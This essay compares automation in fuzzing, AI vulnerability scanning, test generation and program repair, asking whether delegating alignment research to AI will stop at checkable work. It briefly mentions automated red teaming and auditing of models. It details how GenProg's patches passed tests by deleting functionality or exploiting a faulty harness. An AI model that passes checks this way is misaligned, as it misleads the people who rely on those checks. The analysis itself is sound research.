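# What automated testing in software, mathematics and drug discovery suggests about delegating alignment research

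## The question, and how the cases are compared

In software testing, mathematics and drug discovery, automation first took over the tasks whose results a machine could check. Some programs feed random or malformed input to other programs until one crashes, others search for proofs, and robots test compounds in bulk. The work also includes fixing the bugs, coming up with the ideas behind proofs and designing molecules, as well as deciding which bugs, theorems and diseases deserve the effort and what the results mean. The question is whether automation later extended to these other tasks.

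The answer matters because AI laboratories have begun handing alignment research to AI and hope to hand over much of it. This research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Evaluation is among the first parts the laboratories have handed over. By January 2026, according to Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), the AI company Anthropic was using its model Claude for "automated auditing", in which one AI agent tries to get the model under test to behave badly and a second model grades the transcript. If automating checkable work has usually led to automating design and judgment, this is an early step towards automating much more of the research. If automation has usually stopped at checkable work, the laboratories may end up with a great many test results and the same few people to interpret them.

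### The proposal to automate alignment research

Leike, who worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, set out the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike argued that people may be unable to solve alignment once and for all, but may not have to. They could instead build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster and try more things in parallel. On the podcast AXRP, in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described OpenAI's similar plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. The attraction is mostly speed, because human researchers are "slow and scarce", as Carlsmith puts it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025),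 and the work may have to be done very fast.

Much of the 2022 argument hangs on the premise that evaluation is often easier than generation. Leike found it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. The larger number strains the premise. A researcher who gave each of a million ideas one minute would need about eight working years to get through them, so sampling on that scale pays only if something cheaper than a researcher does most of the sorting. (Leike allowed for AI assistance with the evaluating, but then somebody has to know that the assistant is any good.)

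The idea met resistance early. In 2022 Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for researchers, published a call for examples titled *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, who held that any system able to do such research would already be dangerously powerful. Ought also worried that if 70% of alignment research is easy to automate and AI can't help with the other 30%, the 30% remains the bottleneck. If those percentages are shares of working time, and machines do their part instantly, the research as a whole goes only 3.3 times as fast (1 divided by 0.3).

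In what amounts to a reply, Leike argued in 2026 that decisions calling for research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. If that fraction were 5%, for example, automating everything else could speed up the work at most twentyfold. The argument is reasonable for today's workload but weaker for future ones, since people who receive thousands of results may well spend more time choosing among them.

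### A spell-checker and an editor

Comparing software with chemistry requires a common vocabulary, most of which a spell-checker can illustrate. A spell-checker looks up each word of a document in a stored list and underlines any that are missing. That lookup is a *check*, a procedure that settles, without expert opinion, whether a candidate passes. A *candidate* is whatever is submitted to the check, which here is a word but elsewhere may be an input to a program, a patch, a proof, a compound or a method for training a model. The *generator* is the person or program that produces candidates, here the writer. The *harness* is the code or apparatus that connects a check to the thing under test. For the spell-checker, this is the code that opens the file, splits the text into words and skips web addresses. The word list is useless without it, and a new file format needs a new harness.

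A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for an outcome one cares about but cannot measure directly. For example, a teacher who marks essays by counting spelling mistakes is using the count as a proxy for the quality of the writing. *Predictive validity* is how closely scores on a proxy track the outcome. Researchers often give it as a correlation, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that knowing one is no help in a straight-line prediction of the other. The spelling count probably has some predictive validity among ten-year-olds, but it would have next to none among professional novelists. It can also lose its predictive validity, because a pupil who learns that the count decides the mark can bring it to zero by sticking to short words.

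Unlike a spell-checker, an editor also does design and judgment. *Design* is producing a new thing to meet a stated aim, such as rewriting a muddled paragraph so that a reader can follow it. *Judgment* is deciding which aim to pursue, which check to use as a stand-in for it, and what a result shows. An editor uses judgment to decide that an article should explain rather than persuade, that spelling can wait until the second draft, or that a page with no flagged misspellings is still not fit to print.

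### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers draw a related distinction, due to Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as a spectrum. At one end are *crisp tasks*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, where success can be verified and experts reliably agree. At the other are *fuzzy tasks*, such as working out what a research paper implies, which have no clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may differ.

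Bowkis and colleagues count recognising objects in pictures as a fuzzy task, because it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer right. But a machine that looks for buses is easy to supervise, because anyone can see whether a picture contains one. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, where they argue that errors could go undetected. They think alignment research is full of these tasks because it relies on proxies. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can usually measure the capability, adjust the training and measure again, but those trying to make a model safe cannot responsibly release it to find out whether it will do harm. They rely instead on behavioural tests, signals from inside the model or experiments on weaker models, and must then judge how much any of these reveals about the harm the model would do in use.

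Single tasks are often mixed as well. Automated red teaming, in which an AI system attacks a model to expose its faults, is less crisp than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it involves decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what happened.

Tasks can also be hard to check for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some tasks are merely slow to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. Other tasks are unsafe to check by outcome, which Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*,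 suggests is part of what people mean by "fuzzy". These obstacles need different remedies. A faster test would help with the diet, but not with a question where experts cannot agree on what a good answer looks like.

### Why checkable work goes first

The simplest reason is that running a check takes little human effort. A computer can look up a million words without an editor's help.

A program can also use a check to guide a search. It can generate candidates by almost any method, however crude, keep the ones that pass or come closest, and vary those. This works best where solving takes far more effort than checking, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. For example, solving a sudoku may take many attempts, but checking a finished grid takes very little effort. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it, and checking an essay full of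 factual claims can take longer than writing it.

For systems that learn, there is a further reason. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then adjusts the model so that behaviour like its high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Where a program can compute the score, this can go on for an enormous number of attempts with nobody watching. Wei builds on this in what the essay calls *verifier's law*. The more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in Wei's sense:

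- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- verifying a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can verify many solutions at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail.

One problem that has all five is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Wei gave it as an example of a problem suited to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale, and expected AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years.

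"Law" overstates the claim, because nobody has a unit of verifiability and so the proportion can't be literal. Wei's evidence is that most of the benchmarks proposed in AI were easy to verify and that AI had solved them by the time Wei wrote. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record holds few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have been seen to fail. *benchmarking real work* (2026), another LessWrong post, finds the same bias in benchmarks generally. They over-represent tasks on which a model can improve its score step by step, which makes models look more capable than they are. The mechanism behind the law is more convincing than the track record, because a score that a program can compute can be used to train a model.

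The law predicts that checkable work should be automated first, and that work with a fast and faithful check should be automated before work with a slow or noisy one. It doesn't imply that the remaining work will follow. The fourth property, that the verdict tracks real quality, assumes a proxy with high predictive validity, and somebody has to find one. Wei notes that effort beforehand can make a task more checkable, for instance writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of test cases for a programming problem. It is natural to picture people doing this work in both examples, but the law leaves open whether machines can do it too.

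Alignment researchers have followed the same order in choosing what to automate. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls experimental research the most obvious fit for current AI, rather than conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it. *Automated alignment researchers* (AARs) are AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments with little human direction. The first AARs worked on problems whose results could be scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem where a single number measures success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with faults, such as deception, that already had public benchmarks.

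### Five stages, and the choice of cases

Asking whether a field "is automated" lumps together things that can come apart. The work in each of the fields compared here divides into five stages:

1. **Running the check.** A machine applies the test and records the result.
2. **Generating candidates.** A machine produces the things to test, often in bulk and with little insight.
3. **Designing things that must pass the check.** A machine produces the fix, the proof or the molecule that people wanted.
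4. **Building the check or harness.** A machine writes the test, or the code or apparatus that connects it to a new target.
5. **Choosing aims and interpreting results.** A machine decides what is worth pursuing and what the outcome shows.

For the word processor, the first stage is the lookup, and the second is a program that suggests corrections. The third is rewriting the paragraph, the fourth is compiling the word list and writing the code that reads the file, and the fifth is most of an editor's job. Building a check takes judgment as well as design, because whoever writes the word list has to decide what counts as a word.

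The line between generating and designing is blurry, because a long enough blind search may find something as good as a person's invention. A workable test is what happens to the candidate afterwards. An input that crashes a program is useful only because it exposes a flaw in the program, while a patch that passes the tests goes into the software. A field need not automate these tasks in the order they are numbered, and could well automate the building of harnesses before it automates the design of fixes.

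The cases come from software, mathematics, drug discovery and laboratories in which robots choose their own experiments. In most of them, machines were running checks long before current language models existed, so there has been time to see whether the later stages followed. The checks also vary a good deal in quality. A proof checker very rarely accepts a false proof, while a test on cells in a dish can be a poor guide to a compound's effect in a patient.

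A few cases cannot establish a general law, and these are not a random sample. They are all fields in which somebody found a usable check, and a field where people looked for one without success would be just as instructive. The cases are also not fully independent, because much of the recent progress in both program repair and theorem proving relies on language models. They are better suited to refuting sweeping claims. One field in which machines went from running checks to choosing worthwhile aims would be enough to show that the step is possible. The fact that machines have not yet reached a stage is much weaker evidence that they cannot, since they may still reach it later.

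## Automatic bug finding by fuzzing, 1988 to 2026

Running a program to see whether it crashes is one of the easiest checks in software. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, came to it by accident. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, he had logged on to an office computer from home, and rain on the telephone line kept inserting stray characters into his commands. Such noise was common, but it also crashed programs, including basic UNIX utilities that should have printed an error message and stopped.

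*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reports the results of a project Miller set for a graduate class. A program called fuzz produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time, and scripts fed them to one utility after another. A utility failed if it crashed or looped forever, and passed otherwise. The scripts detected crashes by looking for a file that the operating system left behind. The team tested 88 utilities, most of them on six versions of UNIX, and roughly 25% to 33% of the utilities failed on each version.

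Fuzzing is easy to automate because the check doesn't depend on what a program is for. The rules on UW-Madison's project web page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, don't require a program to respond sensibly to the input, and they allow it to exit quietly. A calculator that gave 5 as the answer to 2 + 2 would pass. The same test therefore worked on compilers, spell-checkers and text editors. Most of the utilities read a plain stream of characters, so one simple harness worked for nearly all of them. The team wrote a second harness for programs designed for a person typing at a keyboard.

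People traced the failures to mistakes in the code, sorted the mistakes into types and suggested fixes. They also had to help with the check for failures, since a program that seems to hang may only be waiting for more input. When Miller's group repeated the study in 2020, a person still looked at every apparent hang.

### The same mistakes for thirty years

Miller's group gave away the tools, the test data and the bug reports, and promoted them to the major UNIX vendors. Miller, Zhang and Heymann recall in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) that reviews of the first paper were "outright hostile and insulting". The group tested again in 1995 (Miller, Koski and colleagues, *Fuzz Revisited*), 2006 and 2020. The table gives the number of utilities that crashed or hung.

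| System | Earlier test | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SunOS | 22 of 77 (29%), 1990 | 18 of 80 (23%), 1995 |
| HP-UX | 24 of 72 (33%), 1990 | 13 of 74 (18%), 1995 |
| AIX | 12 of 49 (24%), 1990 | 15 of 74 (20%), 1995 |
| Linux | 5 of 55 (9%), 1995 | 9 of 74 (12%), 2020 |
| macOS | 10 of 135 (7%), 2006 | 12 of 76 (16%), 2020 |
| FreeBSD | none | 15 of 78 (19%), 2020 |

The lists of utilities changed between studies, so small differences mean little. The rise on Linux, for example, is about two programs. But by 2020 fuzzing was well known and the tools had been free for thirty years, and Miller's group had hoped such failures would be rare.

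The 1995 results mostly reflect a failure to fix known bugs. About 40% of the bugs the group had reported in 1990 were still present in exactly the same form, according to a passage that the security firm Trail of Bits quotes in *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018). Vendors could have got the list of bugs, and the means to find more, for free. Trail of Bits estimates that large software companies took another 15 to 20 years to make fuzzing standard practice.

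The 2020 results are more about how people write code. As in 1990, many failures came from loops that ran past the end of their allocated memory, and programmers had introduced some of the faults as recently as 2019. Finding such bugs does not stop programmers from writing new ones. Some fixes replaced a bug with a more complicated version of it, according to *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter on these studies. Changing the programming language did not eliminate failures either. Rust is designed to rule out many memory errors, but 3 of the 14 utilities rewritten in Rust hung.

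### Coverage-guided fuzzing

In 1995, Miller's group tested programs with graphical interfaces, which receive messages in a fixed format. Purely random bytes mostly exercised the code that handles the format. The tests reached deeper into the programs and found more bugs when the group made the messages progressively more valid, but this required somebody to describe the format first.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets around much of this by using the program under test as a source of hints. The loop runs as follows:

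1. A person supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files for a program that opens images.
2. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for instance by flipping some bits, deleting a stretch or splicing in part of another file.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which parts of the code the program executed.
4. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for diagnosis.
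5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
6. It returns to the second step, and may go round millions of times.

The fifth step can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program opens only files that begin with a particular four-character label, and it checks the characters one at a time. Random files would pass about once in 4.3 billion attempts, because each of the four bytes has 256 possible values. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the label one character at a time, because an input with the right first character reaches the code that checks the second. If each mutation changes one of the four characters at random, each character takes about 1,000 attempts, and the whole label about 4,000. If the program compares all four characters at once, a partial match reaches no new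 code and the advantage disappears, which is one reason to start from good samples.

A crash either happens or doesn't, so crashes alone don't indicate whether a search is getting closer to a bug. Code coverage provides the graded signal that Wei listed among the properties of an easily verified task. Many memory errors do no visible damage when they occur, so developers now make the check stricter by fuzzing with software that monitors memory and halts the program at the first illegal access.

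Google put the technique to work on a large scale with OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects around the clock and reports bugs privately to the developers. By November 2024, eight years after it started, it had reported more than 11,000 vulnerabilities and helped maintainers to fix them, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). (A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm.)

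### Who writes the harness

Most of the open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz lack the common interface that Miller's utilities shared. Many are libraries, collections of functions that other programs call. A function that decodes text needs different preparation from one that opens a database, so each function needs its own *fuzz target*, or harness, a short piece of code that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into suitable arguments and calls the function. For years people wrote these harnesses by hand.

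Developers didn't write enough fuzz targets, the code that connects a fuzzer to the software it tests. SecurityWeek's *Google Brings AI Magic to Fuzz Testing With Eye-Opening Results* quotes Google as saying in 2023 that its OSS-Fuzz service covered only around 30% of a project's code on average. The machines had ample time to run, but no fuzz targets connected them to the other 70%. Google estimated that raising coverage by hand to the level it wanted would take at least a day for one small project, tinyxml2. At that rate, the service's more than 1,000 projects would take one person at least four years.

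Google divided the work on a fuzz target into five steps: drafting it; fixing compilation errors; running it briefly and correcting obvious mistakes; running it for longer and triaging the crashes, which means finding what caused each one and whether it matters; and fixing the vulnerabilities. In August 2023 it reported that a language model could do the first two. The model's early drafts did not compile. After engineers revised its instructions, the new targets raised coverage by 1.5 to 31 percentage points, with the largest gain in tinyxml2, from 38% to 69%.

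Google reported that by November 2024 language models were handling the first four steps. The AI-written targets had raised coverage in 272 projects and added more than 370,000 lines of coverage. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The work uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google thought that this flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written target could have found it.

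The 26 bugs are few compared with the service's total of 11,000, but they were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, so the easy ones had been found.

Triage has to determine whether a crash comes from a bug in the library or a mistake in the harness. In one of Google's examples, the harness passed data to a compression library and then released the memory too early, so the library crashed when it tried to read the data. A language model correctly attributed the crash to the harness, using the crash report and the source code. Google did not yet trust such verdicts enough to drop human review, and it had no results for the fifth step, fixing the vulnerability.

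Google also warned against treating coverage as proof of safety. Even a project with 100% coverage could have plenty of bugs, because coverage only measures whether a line ran, and a line may be harmless with one set of values and fail with another. In the cJSON project, an AI-written target found a new vulnerability even though a person had already written a target for the same function.

### Models that read the code

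Fuzzing finds bugs by triggering them. A language model can also look for them by reading the source code, as a human reviewer does. In 2024 Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's security and AI researchers, found an exploitable memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to that year and credits Google's Project Zero, one of the teams behind Big Sleep. The number of AI-discovered vulnerabilities stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. One Anthropic model, released in February 2026, found over 500.

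Reading code with a model has advantages that no improvement in fuzzing would bring. Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, listed several in an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). A model can start without a harness, and the code does not have to build or run on a particular platform. The model can also trace a problem into other software the project relies on, compare the code with its comments, and apply knowledge of the network protocols involved.

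But reading code produces a claim, which can be false, whereas fuzzing produces a crash. For a while, most of these claims were false. In mid-2025, about 20% of submissions to curl were AI-generated nonsense and only about 5% were legitimate, according to a slide deck from GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Stenberg's talk describes one report in which the faulty function did not exist and the record of the crash was made up.

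That phase ended quickly. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), published in October, that false reports had practically vanished since the spring. One likely reason is that models got better at producing a *reproducer*, code or input that makes the alleged fault occur. With a reproducer, a machine can again check the claim. Stenberg remarks that building one used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes a prompt or two.

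The research group Epoch AI came to a similar view of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, but that the evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI thought the clearer gain was in fewer false alarms and better estimates of severity, partly because a model that can demonstrate a flaw can confirm that it is real.

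Curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, but other vulnerabilities remained. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg reported that scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI were finding nothing more. According to its own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), the security company AISLE submitted 29 findings within days of his report, six of which became published vulnerabilities. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that no bugs remain, as is full coverage from a fuzzer.

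### The load on maintainers

Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its security team had seven members in September 2025. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), the team was then receiving three or four reports a week, and each took anything from hours to several days to assess, usually with several people involved. By May 2026 more than one report was arriving each day. In the third week of October it was about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. If each took only two hours to assess, assessment alone would take 20 hours of work a day.

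Most of the reports that overwhelmed curl's maintainers were good ones. A hallucinated report is irritating, but a maintainer who knows the signs can dismiss it quickly. Higher-quality reports take longer to deal with, as Stenberg notes in his slides. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, and in *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In October they announced that they would handle low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that every key maintainer was overloaded and that the team saw no end to the reports.

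Other projects are in a similar position to curl. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, reports that 88,601 vulnerabilities had been published worldwide in 2026 by 29 October, up 125% on the same date in 2025. Unpaid volunteers do most of the sorting of vulnerability reports in open-source projects.

Reviewing a scan's findings can also cost far more than running the scan. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Contrast sells security products and presumably chose its example selectively, but the same calculation applies to any scan whose findings people have to sort.

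In a pilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft sorted thousands of raw AI findings before maintainers saw them, producing 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Part of the filtering was automatic. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the scanning system, in which one AI agent flags suspect code, a second tries to refute the finding and a third tries to prove it. A failed refutation raises the system's confidence but is still only one model's assessment of another's output, so the attempted proof comes closest to a check.

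Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the findings by hand and worked out remedies, spending about two days on each project, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them. Stenberg's experience at curl is a little different, since assessing a reported flaw is the slow part and the fix is usually quick. Both projects depend on a few people who know the code, and their attention is scarce.

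### Bug or vulnerability?

Much of that attention goes to deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities. In November 2026 curl received its first results from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service modelled on OSS-Fuzz in which an AI model scans open-source code. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were "just bugs", three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. By these verdicts, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified real bugs, but only five (11%) identified vulnerabilities.

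The gap is so wide because the second verdict depends on facts outside the code. Suppose a program crashes when it reads a badly formed settings file. If only the program's owner can write that file, the crash is a nuisance. If the same code runs on a server that accepts files from strangers, anyone can shut the server down. The faulty line and the crash are the same in both cases, but who controls the input and what they stand to gain are different, and a crash detector cannot detect either.

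Many of curl's borderline cases are of this sort. Stenberg complained in October that AI models try sequences of commands and combinations of options that do something unexpected but that hardly any real application would use. In other cases the fault occurs every time, so a developer would notice it before releasing anything. Stenberg argues that labelling such bugs as vulnerabilities protects no one and obliges many organisations to respond. To apply that argument to a particular bug, a maintainer needs a good idea of how people use curl.

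The line between a bug and a vulnerability also moves. Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April 2026 records that Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability that month and then reclassified it as a bug. By November the project had deliberately raised its threshold for the lowest severity level. Where to set that threshold is partly a policy choice about how much disruption a remote risk justifies, and this choice explains part of the scanner's poor score. The scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity, so it was not exaggerating their seriousness, but its threshold for that level was lower than the one the maintainers now use.

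Machines could still become better at making this decision. Stenberg concedes that human reporters misjudge the same line, and Epoch found Mythos Preview better than its predecessors at estimating severity. A model with curl's written policy and good information about how applications use the library might do much better than 11%, though it would still be applying a threshold that the maintainers had chosen.

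### The stages reached by late 2026

Machines have generated the inputs and run the check since Miller's class in 1988. Language models began to take over the next stage, building the harness, in 2023. Designing the fix has been slower to automate. Some of the patches submitted with the November reports to curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to write the fix.

Choosing aims and interpreting results have been only partly automated. Models can distinguish a fault in the harness from a fault in the program, discard some of their own false alarms and propose a severity. People still decided which findings deserved action at curl and in the Microsoft pilot, and they also decided that curl could do without vulnerability reports for a month.

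## Test generation and automatic program repair

To catch a calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2, a test needs the expected answer, 4, as well as the input. A *test oracle* is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and software researchers call the difficulty of getting one the *oracle problem*.

Almost no program should crash, so a crash can serve as a test oracle, a way to tell whether a program behaved correctly, without extra work from the tester. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this an "implicit" oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. For subtler errors, a tester can take the expected answer from a formal specification, if someone has written one, or from an earlier version of the program, if that version was right. Most testers in industry have neither, so a person has to judge the output. With a payroll program, that can mean using tax rules and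 the contract to work out by hand what an employee should have been paid. Barr and colleagues remark that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs, and that none of the advances dealt with checking the outputs.

### Tests that come from the code

Randoop and EvoSuite are two well-known tools that generate tests for Java programs. Randoop, which Carlos Pacheco and Michael Ernst introduced in 2007, strings together random calls to a program's functions and builds longer sequences from those that run without an error. EvoSuite, which Gordon Fraser and Andrea Arcuri introduced in 2011, starts with random test suites and measures how much of the program each one executes, usually by counting branches (the two ways that each "if" can go). It then swaps tests between the better suites and alters tests at random to find suites that execute more of the program.

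These tools check a few general rules, such as Randoop's rule that any object must equal itself, but otherwise they get their expected answers by running the program and recording what it returns. Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more and charges £4 on the rest, but the programmer has written "more than 50". A generator tries an order of exactly £50, records the £4 charge, and writes a test that expects £4. The test passes, and it will fail when somebody fixes the bug. Such tests are useful for catching accidental changes to a working program, but they can't show that the program is correct.

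A test suite can reach full coverage by executing every line without checking any of the results, so coverage doesn't reveal the problem. UKRI's *Explorative Test Oracle Generation*, a description of a publicly funded research project, criticizes the usual measures of test quality for the same reason.

*Mutation testing* is a better check on the tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the test suite on every copy. The score is the share of these mutants that make at least one test fail. A suite that never checks the program's output will score badly, since it can catch only the mutants that crash. EvoSuite uses mutants this way to decide which recorded answers to keep in a test.

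But mutation testing also takes the existing program as its standard. One mutant of the shop's program will change "more than 50" to "at least 50", which is the correct rule. The generated test fails on this mutant, and the tool counts that as the suite catching a fault.

### GenProg

If a test suite can say whether a program works, a machine can use it to search for repairs. GenProg, the best-known early system of this kind, needs a faulty program, a set of tests that the program passes, and at least one test that it fails because of the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, describe the loop:

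1. GenProg weights the program's statements by suspicion. A statement that only the failing tests execute gets ten times the weight of one that passing tests also execute.
2. It makes a batch of random patches. Each one deletes a suspicious statement, replaces it, or inserts another in front of it. The new statements are copies from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch and runs the failing tests along with a random sample of the others. The score is the number of tests passed, with the originally failing tests counting double.
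4. It picks high-scoring patches, mixes their edits in pairs, mutates the results and scores them again.
5. It stops when a patch passes the whole suite, or when it runs out of time.

Using only statements copied from the same program keeps the search manageable. The search can still find a fix, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it correctly in another.

In 2012 Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. Developers had cared enough about each bug to fix it themselves. The researchers reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105. On average, a successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 in rented computing.

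### The patches, re-examined

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reran GenProg's 414 reported patches. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests they had supposedly passed.

The flaws were in the test scripts and the harness. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check what it had done to the image. For PHP, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run the test script itself, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script could count as a pass.

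Qi and colleagues then checked whether the 110 patches were correct. Five were, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs. In total, 104 of the patches amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality or returning early to skip it. The team also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for three of the bugs and test-passing patches for 27, while GenProg found correct patches for two and test-passing patches for 18.

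Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran the system again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. When they added tests to exclude those as well, it produced none. One possible reason is that the correct patches were mostly outside the space it searched. Another is that most of the bugs came with only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed all the others, so the score could not show whether a patch was getting closer to a fix. Fuzzers had solved the equivalent problem by using coverage, but GenProg had no similar measure of progress.

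### A wrong patch that passes every test

A small example shows why deletion does so well. A bank's program is supposed to refuse any withdrawal larger than the balance:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance: refuse
    return balance - amount
```

The programmer typed `>=` where `>` was needed, so customers can't empty their accounts. The test suite consists of the first two rows of this table.

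| Withdrawal | Right result | Faulty program | Program with the "if" line deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30 from £100 | £70 left | £70 left | £70 left |
| £100 from £100 | £0 left | refused | £0 left |
| £500 from £100 (no test) | refused | refused | £400 overdrawn |

Deleting the line passes both tests and lets anybody withdraw any amount. GenProg can always try deleting a line, but it can find the correct patch only if the corrected line already appears elsewhere in the program. Researchers say that such a patch *overfits* the tests, meaning that it satisfies the examples but not the rule behind them. A test for the third row would rule out this patch but not one that refuses only withdrawals above £400.

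The same thing happened in libtiff. A faulty safety check fired when it shouldn't have. One test exposed this, but no test verified that the check fired when it should. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

The libtiff suite would have seemed adequate when only people were using it. A human developer knows roughly what a test is for and wants the program to work, so one failing test is enough of a hint. Qi and colleagues conclude that a suite adequate for people can be inadequate for a search that has no other information. They also point to Prophet, a system that had learned from successful human patches what a good patch tends to look like. Prophet correctly fixed 14 of the same 105 bugs.

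### The AI Cyber Challenge

Language models took that idea much further, since their training data includes vast amounts of human code and many human patches. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested them in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 and patched 43 (68%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. The security news site CyberScoop reported that all 11 patched flaws were in Java programs and none in C.

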